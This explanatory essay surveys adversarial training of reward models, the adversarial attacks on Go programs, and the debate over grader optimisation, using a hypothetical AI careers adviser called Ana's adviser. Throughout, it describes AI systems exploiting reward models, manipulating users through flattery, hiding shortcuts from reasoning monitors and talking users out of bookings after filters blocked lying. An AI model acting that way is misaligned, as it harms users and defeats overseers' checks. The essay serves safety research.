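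Each reward model had a different weakness. The smallest gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, the medium-sized one to long answers with nonsense text in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. Answers that exploited a weakness in one of the two larger models did not work on the other.

To repair a model, the researchers paired each bad answer with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original ratings and trained a new approval model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, probably because the bad answers were too similar to one another.

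Chatbots trained against the repaired models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as chatbots trained against ordinary ones. In the gold-model test, however, their peak quality was only slightly higher. Adversarial training therefore mainly delayed the decline in quality. A developer who already stops training well short of the peak would gain little besides a wider margin for error, and adversarial training takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

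### Medium and high strength

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study reward models together with the models that rank search results, since both score text. In training, they alter an answer slightly, for example by swapping letters or words, or insert unrelated sentences into it, and penalise the model if the altered version scores higher than the original. Nobody has to label the altered text, because these changes don't turn a bad answer into a good one.

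They then tested how often a long series of small edits could make a reward model score a rejected answer above the one people had preferred. Crude edits to letters and words worked 93% of the time against an ordinary reward model and 63% of the time against one trained with a combination of methods, where successful attempts also needed more edits. With plausible word substitutions, the combined training barely lowered the rate, from 99% to 97%. Training against altered words often did little to protect models from inserted sentences, and vice versa, although reward models were a partial exception. No method fully protected any model against any attack.

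These rates look bad partly because the researchers allowed up to 512 rounds of edits. They found that allowing fewer rounds makes a model look more robust than it is. A developer who tests Ana's adviser with a weak search could overestimate its robustness in the same way.

Tamber and colleagues also compared two strengths of adversarial training. Medium strength gave the best predictions of held-back ratings. High strength penalised the model's failures at least twice as heavily, and the resulting combined model predicted held-back ratings worse than a model with no adversarial training. The researchers trained chatbots against both versions and had a separate language model compare their answers with those of a chatbot trained against an ordinary reward model. The chatbots trained against each version won about 46% of the comparisons and lost 39 to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference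 between medium and high strength was not statistically significant.

A developer who relied on held-back ratings would have rejected the high-strength model, although it was better to train against than the ordinary one. The improvement was modest, and another language model judged the quality. But the chatbots stayed closer to their starting behaviour, which is some evidence that they had found fewer errors to exploit.

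### Who decides that an answer is bad

Adv-RM treats strong disagreement between two models as a sign that an answer is bad. In the gold-model test, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 among the answers the search produced, so the assumption was reasonable there. Among ordinary answers, the correlation was only −0.05.

The method can't label a plan that both models score highly. In the next table, an average plan scores 0 with each model. The search's reward is the tested model's score minus ten times the second model's score, a weight within the range that Bukharin and colleagues tried.

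| Plan | Tested model | Second model | Reward to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Padded | 2 | −1 | 12 |
| Flattering | 3 | 3 | −27 |

The padded plan gets the highest reward, so the search will produce plans like it and the loop will correct them. The flattering plan gets the lowest, so training steers the search away from it. After two rounds the search would find nothing more, and the flattering plan would still outscore the honest one under both models. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss shared errors, where every model wrongly rates an answer highly.

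The choice of second model therefore determines which failures the loop can find. If the second model predicted what Ana would think on day one, given an honest description of the month, it might score the flattering plan −2. The reward would be 3 + 20 = 23, and the search would produce flattering months for the developer to label. But as with the worst-case rule, the search would also find months that change her mind for good reasons, and the loop would label those as bad too.

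The method of Tamber and colleagues has a different limitation because it labels altered copies of existing texts, and a flattering plan may not be based on one. A developer could create such copies by having someone add a known kind of manipulation to honest plans.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) did something similar for legal and compliance advice in *HARVE*. Two attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers. A language model rewrote each answer with one deliberate flaw, keeping its length and structure, and three law students checked the results under the attorneys' supervision. One type of flaw was leaving out caveats, much like telling Ana that her savings would last eleven months without mentioning her insurance and pension. Of eight public reward models, the best preferred the answer with its caveats 77% of the time and the worst 21%.

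The researchers then tried two repairs. The first, further training on the flawed pairs mixed with ordinary ratings, raised the preference for good answers by about 7 percentage points on each model's weakest categories. The second identified the internal features that distinguished flawed answers from good ones in the cases that had fooled the model, and removed those features' influence on the score. This raised the preference by about 21 points. The second repair is also easier to repeat when someone finds a new flaw, while the researchers consider having to repeat further training a serious difficulty. Both repairs depend on a person who knows the flaw and can provide examples of it.

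### Harm that a reader can see

To label a manipulative plan as bad, someone has to recognise the manipulation. This is fairly easy for Ana's flattering month. A careers counsellor reading the description would notice that the exercises record only slights at work, and that the plan advises her to keep her distance from the two friends who disagree. Training an approval model on a few hundred plans like this, labelled as bad, would probably make it score them lower.

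Suppose another plan offers Ana a short conversation with the adviser every evening. The adviser listens, summarises her day accurately, mentions arguments on both sides and answers whatever she asks. Every message would pass inspection. By the end of the month she asks the adviser before making even small decisions and no longer trusts her own judgement about the job, yet she rates the month 9. The harm comes from the combined effect of the thirty conversations. A reviewer reading the plan has no way to tell it from a helpful one, and for some people it would be helpful.

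Labelling this plan would require tracking people who used it. If they follow the plan for a month and the developer checks on them six months later, each round of the loop takes at least seven months, and two rounds take at least fourteen. Adv-RM's two rounds took 672 hours of processor time, which the researchers could spread over many processors. Collecting 1,000 bad examples would also mean letting at least 1,000 people follow plans that the developer already suspects are bad.

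The labels cover some kinds of manipulation much better than others. Suppose one draft in a million is a manipulative plan, reviewers recognise nine in ten of these plans, and retraining removes every plan like the ones they recognise. The rate of manipulative plans falls to one in ten million, and the chance that a search of a million drafts includes at least one falls from 63% to about 10%. With ten million drafts, the chance is 63% again, so retraining lets the developer search ten times as many drafts at the same risk. But every manipulative plan that remains is one that the reviewers would like. If they rate some of those plans as good, the next round of training rewards those plans.

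Training can also change the form a failure takes. In tests by Williams and colleagues, judge filters stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of them instead. Similarly, penalising a model for shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning can teach it to take them without mentioning them.

### Whether the loop ends

Go allows a cleaner test, because every finished game has a winner and nobody has to label the result. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The opponent lost to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97% of games. It won because KataGo misjudged the safety of its own stones when they formed a large ring. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although Go players and professionals had used the program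 for about three years.

KataGo's developer began a version of the loop by hand in December 2022, adding positions with such rings to the program's training. Later versions defended well against the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new opponents against them. One of these beat the strongest version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games without using rings. It was trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo. Another used a slightly different kind of ring and won 65%. The developer added positions from both to the training data in February 2024. A third opponent, with a bigger ring, won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 1,000 times as much search per move as it needs to play at a superhuman level.

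Tseng and colleagues also automated the loop for nine rounds, each time training the defending program against the latest opponent and then training the opponent against the improved defender. Given enough search, each defender usually beat the opponent it had trained against and all the earlier ones. These results alone would have made the loop look successful.

Next they trained a new opponent that had never played against the intermediate defenders. It beat the final defender in 81% of games, although it was trained with less than 5% as much computing. It won with another variation on the ring. The variations look much alike to human players and are about equally easy for them to handle, but the defender had learned to handle the ones in its training data without learning the general idea.

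The defence still had some value, since that opponent won only 4% of its games when the defender searched eight times as deeply. But the opponent from the ninth round won 42% of its games even against a defender that searched 128 times as deeply. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either, as a program built on a different design lost 78% of its games to an adapted opponent.

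This casts doubt on the stopping rule in Adv-RM, which ended the loop when one search procedure stopped succeeding. That resembles a Go defender beating the opponents it trained against. A different kind of search would be a stronger test. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired models against standard attacks. Tamber's group also shows that protection against one kind of attack often does not extend to another.

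The number of rounds the loop needs depends on how many kinds of failure exist and how well the model generalises from each. Suppose Ana's manipulative plans come in 50 equally common varieties and each round removes one. After nine rounds, 41 varieties remain, and the chance that a million drafts include at least one manipulative plan has fallen only from 63% to 56%. If three varieties account for nearly all manipulative plans, three rounds are enough. Bukharin and colleagues found that their searches produced very similar answers, so a loop may spend several rounds on one variety before reaching the next.

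A Go program should be easier to defend than an approval model, because only a limited set of moves is legal each turn and defending against an opponent is the purpose of the game. Ana's adviser can choose from far more plans, and its approval model learned from people who can be wrong. But the Go results are too pessimistic for her in one way. The opponents there trained for a long time against a frozen program they could query without limit, whereas an adviser that compares a hundred drafts does no such training. Reinforcement learning against a fixed approval model is closer to the Go case.

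Tseng and colleagues remain somewhat hopeful, because defending against any particular attack took little computing. Finding the attacks in their loop took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. Faster ways of finding varied attacks would allow many more rounds, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They also suggest programs that keep learning during an attack.

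### Strengthening the grader and the planner together

Some proposals in AI safety build on that last idea. Developers would improve the approval model (the grader) and the system that proposes plans (the planner) together, so that at every stage the planner is too weak to exploit the grader, rather than trying to finish the grader before anyone searches against it. The case for this is that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Ana can probably tell a good month from a bad one, even though she could not have devised a good one herself.

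Critics of grader optimisation reply that this holds only when the planner isn't working against the grader. A planner that can model the grader and optimises only for a high grade will propose plans that compromise the grading, and those can be very hard to judge. A human grader is not secure against an equally clever human who wants only a high grade. The critics see no reason for this to improve as planner and grader become more capable, because a better planner also models the grader better. The critic who was about 95% sure that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally capable planner is still about 90% sure when the grader is reasonably smarter than the planner.

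The Go results partly support the critics. The final defender had used more than 20 times as much training computation as the opponent that beat it, so a clear advantage in resources did not make it secure. But the defender was not updated while its opponent trained, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers a grader that keeps learning from human feedback as the planner improves. It argues that correcting the grader seems relatively easy as long as the planner hasn't fooled the people giving the feedback and their corrections arrive in time. Ana's padded month meets both conditions, since any rater who has tried it will complain within days. But Ana is pleased with the evening conversations, and evidence of their harm arrives months later, when the developer may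 already have retrained the adviser many times.

The proposal also needs graders to become more robust as they become more capable. The essay suggests measuring both trends, because the gap between planner and grader will widen if robustness grows more slowly than capability. Making graders larger doesn't seem to be enough to close it. On the pairs of good and flawed answers from *HARVE*, a reward model with 20 billion parameters preferred the good answer 79.9% of the time. Smaller models from another family scored 82.8% with 3 billion parameters and 84.1% with 8 billion.

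The essay gives rough personal estimates of when AI systems will become robust enough that nobody can exploit them to cause a catastrophe: a 20% chance before AI transforms the economy, 45% afterwards and 35% never. It cites the history of encryption as a reason for some hope. Codebreakers defeated every important cipher for a long time, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the United States adopted in 2001, has withstood more than two decades of attempts to break it. Anyone who breaks a cipher can prove it by reading the message, and others can then repair or replace the cipher. But when a plan wins Ana over by wearing down her judgement, she is the person best placed to report the failure, and she thinks the plan worked.

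## Not making the score the goal

A planner and a grader work against each other only if the planner is trying to get high grades. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Alex Turner, the AI researcher who gave the 95% estimate about graders, argues that developers should build systems that pursue something else, so that a secure grader isn't needed.

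### Caring about work and caring about grades

The evaluation-child's counterpart in the thought experiment is the "value-child", whose mother makes him care about working hard rather than about her opinion of his work. Turner imagines the value-child's first day at school. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in maths. He would learn less, so he identifies the conversation as the cause and leaves with a question about the homework.

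The value-child also evaluates plans, since he predicts their consequences and prefers some to others. But his planning succeeds only if he pays attention in maths, while the evaluation-child's succeeds if his model of his mother returns a high number. In this debate, a system cares about something if its predictions about that thing decide what it does. An adviser that cared about Ana's decision would choose plans by predicting how much each would teach her. One that cared about her approval would choose them by predicting how the approval model would score them. Both might recommend dinner with her sceptical friends, but the second adviser would drop the dinner as soon as it found a plan that scored higher.

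Turner thinks that values, unlike graders, don't have to be exact. Turner defines a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for a sweet that comes into view, and it would survive the loss of many of them. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about physics will probably both learn a lot. A grader has to meet a stricter standard if a system searches for the plan that the grader scores highest, because the search can fail if even one plan is greatly overrated.

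Turner also expects a system that can think about its own thinking to protect its values. Suppose a system that wants diamonds considers imagining in detail a superintelligence designed to persuade it of something. It can predict that this would probably lead to fewer diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead. It may still overrate a plan by accident, but it has no reason to search for plans that fool it.

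On these grounds Turner rejects every design that aims for a high output from a grader. These designs include systems that seek high ratings from an overseer, even one helped by AI assistants, and systems that seek a favourable verdict from an imagined, idealised humanity. They also include approval-directed agents, which take the action a person would rate highest, unless the agents choose from a small menu of actions. Turner thinks adding more graders or using a smarter one doesn't help, because the planner would still be trying to fool them.

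### Reward that shapes a system and reward that it pursues

Developers can still train on ratings. A reward in training makes the computation behind the rewarded behaviour more likely to run again, but the system need not represent the reward. Suppose a game-playing system earns a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the far right of the level. Training could produce a system that heads for coins or one that heads right. Both would earn the same reward without pursuing it, and they would behave differently only if someone moved the coin.

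The approval score can therefore affect Ana's adviser in different ways, and the evidence that bears on them differs too.

| Where the score acts | How Ana might get the flattering month | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| During training only | Flattery earned high scores, so it became a habit | Training on simulated users, hired readers and real users' reactions |
| In choosing among finished drafts | The adviser drafts the month by chance, and it wins | Best-of-n experiments with gold models |
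| As the adviser's goal | The adviser works out that flattery scores well and designs the month around it | Mostly thought experiments; the trained attacks on reward models and Go programs come nearest |

Turner's argument applies most directly to an adviser whose goal is the score. Best-of-n is a mixed case because the part that drafts plans ignores the score, but the adviser as a whole always returns the highest-scoring draft. Turner does not count picking the best of five ideas as grader optimisation, but separately warns against taking the maximum over all possible plans. A search over a million drafts lies between the two. Whether it counts as grader optimisation matters less for Ana than how many of the drafts are manipulative.

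Changing the goal helps least when training has already made flattery a habit. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and in its private notes it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. If those notes reflect how it chose its replies, it was acting on a distorted idea of what helps people, which it had learned in training, rather than pursuing a thumbs-up. The notes are weak evidence of the chatbot's real reasons, but they show that a system can manipulate people without any sign of wanting a high score.

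### Almost the right values

In the online debate that followed Turner's essays, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that good values would remove the danger but asked how anyone would instil them. The mother might instead produce an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers who want a system to make diamonds could mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the system for it.

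If Ana's developers reward months that leave people feeling sure of their decision, the adviser may come to value that feeling. It would then recommend the flattering month without trying to fool any grader, because thirty mornings of praise do make people feel sure.

Turner answered that slightly wrong values don't lead a system to search for plans that exploit the difference. A child who likes mocha doesn't look for ways to disagree with a parent who likes latte. But Turner accepted that a system that valued only paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people. Shah agreed that a value can survive losing a few of its small rules, but said the worry is about rules that favor the wrong thing. For example, a system that likes pretty, transparent rocks might make diamonds throughout its training and later fill the universe with quartz.

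Another participant suggested that pursuing grades must be worse because it adds a second gap. Developers have to get the right goal into the system either way, but with grades they also need the grades to match what people want. Shah replied that the size of the gaps matters more than their number. Turner roughly summarised the disagreement, guessing at Shah's side of it.

| Task | Kind of system | Turner | Shah |
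|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the system the intended motivation | Pursues grades | Very, very hard | Hard |
| | Acts on its own values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from that motivation | Pursues grades | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| | Acts on its own values | Hard | Hard |

Shah concluded that it is unclear which kind of system is better. A good grader would evaluate the finished plan, the reasoning behind it, and perhaps the system's whole training history. It could reject any plan that made the planner much smarter without also strengthening the grader. A grader can also represent uncertainty about what people want and favour plans that help resolve it, whereas developers who instil a value must decide in advance what to reward.

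A defender of Turner's position objected that a grade-seeking system looks for ways to manipulate the grader even when training has worked as intended. Shah thought this compared a flawed grader with flawless values. A system with flawed values also has reasons to deceive people who might stop it. Shah asked for a failure of grade-seeking systems that has no counterpart in systems that act on their own values.

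Turner is probably right that a grade-seeking adviser has an extra reason to mislead Ana. But developers would use people's judgements to build both the grader and the values of an adviser that doesn't seek grades, so the mistakes in both would come from the same source. If raters reward the flattering month, neither design is safe for her.

### Where the few plans come from

Turner and others stress that real planners consider only a few plans. Shah replied that this does not by itself make them safe, because those plans are not random, so we have to ask how the system generated them.

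Turner sketches a planner that shows why this matters. It starts from a plan to do nothing and draws five possible changes from a model that generates plausible ones. It predicts the consequences of each, keeps the first change that leads to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for high outputs from an evaluator. Turner answered that the difference lies in the model that generates the changes. If past rewards trained that model to make diamonds, it generates plans about diamonds, but if they trained it to get high outputs from the evaluator, it generates plans to study the evaluator's code.

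An adviser that improves a plan piece by piece can search much harder than one that compares the same number of complete plans. Suppose a plan for Ana's month has 20 independent parts, and the adviser compares five options for each part and keeps the highest-scoring one. It compares only 100 options, but its KL divergence from its starting behaviour is 20 × (ln 5 − 4/5), or about 16 nats. A best-of-n search would need about 29 million complete drafts to reach the same divergence.

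Vivek Hebbar, in a comment Turner quotes, described how a planner might protect itself. The planner has its evaluator rate a plan like "search widely and do whatever you rate highest". If the evaluator accounts for its own weaknesses, it gives this plan a low rating because the search would probably find plans that fool it, so the planner doesn't run the search.

An approval model can't do this for Ana by itself. In the earlier example, where one draft in a million is manipulative, searching a million drafts serves her far worse than searching ten thousand, but it raises the winner's average proxy score from about 4.3 to 7.1. An adviser that used the approval model to compare methods of search would therefore choose the harmful one. To avoid that mistake, the adviser needs some view of Ana's interests that doesn't come from the score. Turner expects values to supply that view, without any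 idealised standard behind them.

People have values of their own and still get scammed, join cults and invent dangerous ideologies. One participant in the debate argued that people often reach such ideas while honestly trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to do as much thinking as that society, with as many chances to go wrong. Turner replied that most such cases involve someone who shapes ideas to win people over, but he became somewhat more worried about how common dangerous thoughts are. The same participant feared that a system that avoids maximising would lose to a competitor that maximises. Turner expected the maximiser to lose, because it has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search.

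### Whose idea of manipulation

A system that avoids fooling itself protects its own values, which may not be Ana's. Another critic in the debate pointed out that the system decides which plans count as tricks. The system may see a plan as a clever way to get what it values when its developers see it as exploiting a loophole. An adviser that valued Ana's certainty would guard against plans that only seemed to make her certain, but it would not object to the flattering month, which really does make her certain.

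In an imagined exchange with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, Turner considers the objection that getting smarter is much like considering more options, which could bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner replies that a system that cares about diamonds would not want to become smarter in a way that led it to delude itself. The system would still have to keep its successors' values intact, but Turner expects it to have advantages over people in doing so. If Turner is right, the adviser would try to preserve whatever values it started with, which gives Ana some protection only if those values are good.

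A different critic doubted that values would remain loose influences as a system matures. In their example, the value-child moves to a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. The habits that kept him working depended on his old school, so he has to make "working hard" an explicit goal and plan for it. He can maximise an explicit goal, and a system that turned all its values into one such goal might pursue it to extremes. A reply held that even philosophically minded adults rarely do this. People who grow up trying to be good friends seldom give that up for a theory, partly because their existing values steer them away from it. Both arguments rely on human cases, and it is uncertain how much these reveal about AI systems.

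### Approval of one action at a time

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the best-known proposal for keeping approval as the guide. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a person, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano presents this as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. He notes that Arthur's actions are rated more highly than those of any alternative procedure, but that this doesn't make Arthur optimal.

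A commenter asked whether Arthur would exploit a flaw in human psychology to get the maximum rating. Christiano replied that Arthur could affect the ratings by choosing a well-rated action or by changing how Hugh rates, and that Arthur is built to care only about the choice of action. Hugh also has to rate actions that Arthur does not take. An adviser built this way would have no reason to soften Ana up over thirty mornings, much as it would have no reason to if the developer read her approval on day one. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur might still have some motive to manipulate Hugh.

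Christiano's proposal also relies on making each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. He thought that rating complete plans would bring the problem back, but in an easier form, because Hugh can watch a plan unfold and take other precautions. Hugh can also use Arthur's help to improve the ratings.

Christiano and Turner disagree most about what happens when Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects. Christiano thought the only problem would be that Arthur couldn't use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans, and that developers could fix this by experiment. Turner expects a smart agent with a wide enough range of actions to find some that Hugh badly misjudges. If Ana's adviser chose one of 20 prepared activities each day, Hugh would rate 600 options over the month, whereas someone judging whole months would face 20^30, or about 10^39, plans. If each day's action could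 be any message of a few paragraphs, the advantage of judging one day at a time would mostly disappear.

Small actions can also cause harm in combination, as Ana's thirty evening conversations did. Another commenter noted that a system has to learn what "considered at length" means, and that this is no easier than learning other facts about human judgement.

MONA is close to Christiano's proposal because it also relies on an overseer's advance rating of each action, so Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment is some evidence for the proposal. However, MONA uses approval as a training signal, and the experiment does not show what a system would do if it pursued approval when choosing its actions.

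In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano also described a drawback of caution. He imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can accept the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large space of things the AI could do. Ana's counsellor would face a milder version of this choice if the adviser recommended an unusual job swap for reasons the counsellor could not check.

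### What a designer could do for Ana

A designer who accepts Turner's argument would use ratings to train the adviser, then let it draft a few plans and choose among them by how much each would help Ana decide. No approval model would rank thousands of drafts at run time. The designer would then have to find out what the adviser had learned to value. The equivalent of moving the coin is to test it on requests where flattering people and helping them lead to different advice, such as one from a user whose sceptical friends are right. If the adviser agrees with that user, changing its goal has not been enough.

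A designer persuaded by Shah would train the adviser in much the same way but put more effort into the grader that oversees the training. The designer would give the grader the adviser's reasons for each suggestion and, for some users, information on how they were doing six months later. This designer might also allow a run-time search if the grader had withstood attacks at least as strong as that search.

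Following Christiano, a designer would have the adviser choose one small step at a time, such as tonight's question for Ana. It would pick the step that a careers counsellor would rate highest after long thought, with the rating fixed in advance. The adviser would never submit a whole month for scoring. The counsellor would still need to review the month as it went on and ask whether Ana was seeing less of her friends, because a single evening's rating would not show that.
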